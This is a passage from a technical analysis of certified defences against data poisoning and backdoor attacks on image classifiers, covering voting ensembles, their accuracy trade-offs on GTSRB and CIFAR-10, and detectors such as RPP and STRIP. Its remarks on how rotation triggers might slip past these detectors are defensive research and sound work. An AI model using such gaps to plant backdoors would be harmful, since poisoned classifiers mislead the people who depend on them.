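| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

The GTSRB result with 50 networks matches the size of Wu and colleagues' largest single-class attack, which used about 20 rotated stop signs. But the result applies to ordinary test images, and up to half of those have no guarantee against an attack of this size. The accuracy of 89.20% is also about 8 points below the 97.68% of Wu and colleagues' clean classifier, although the networks differ. The guarantee cannot cover their multiple-class attacks, because 50 networks can never tolerate more than 25 changes and the smallest of these attacks uses about 118 images.

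Using more networks doesn't necessarily give a stronger guarantee. It raises the highest possible margin, but each network trains on less data and makes more mistakes, so the votes agree less. Khaddaj and colleagues see this as a hidden assumption of the method, that a network can do well using only features that occur in many images. Rare features matter in real datasets, and a feature that occurs in ten images of signs appears in the training data of at most ten of the 50 networks.

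Levine and Feizi have a second version that tolerates 176 false labels on GTSRB with an accuracy of 95.80%. It assumes that the attacker can change only labels, so it would cover an attacker who relabelled naturally tilted signs, but not one who added rotated signs.

Later work has improved these guarantees without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several networks on each sample in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture is true and the networks learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Better guarantees would then have to come mainly from networks that need fewer examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against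 Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains much tighter guarantees by also analysing how hard it is to change each network's vote, but these guarantees apply only to false labels and very wide networks.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies against an attacker who changes both the training data and the test image, which addresses triggers that fool even a network trained on clean data. The experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a rotation changes nearly every pixel, so such a certificate is unlikely to extend to large rotation angles.

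Running confusion training first and then letting 50 networks vote on the cleaned data would lose the original guarantee, because a single poison sample could affect which clean images the detector removes, and those images could belong to many parts. Running the detector separately within each part would preserve the guarantee, but each run would have only about 784 signs to work with.

Lin and colleagues state that RPP is guaranteed to detect a poisoned sample if the trigger, measured as a pattern added to the image, is large enough. That condition doesn't seem sufficient. A large trigger could meet it but stop working when the defender adds noise. The prediction would then change a great deal, and RPP would classify the sample as clean. A rotation trigger might behave this way, since STRIP's failure suggests that disturbing a rotated image can destroy the trigger's effect.
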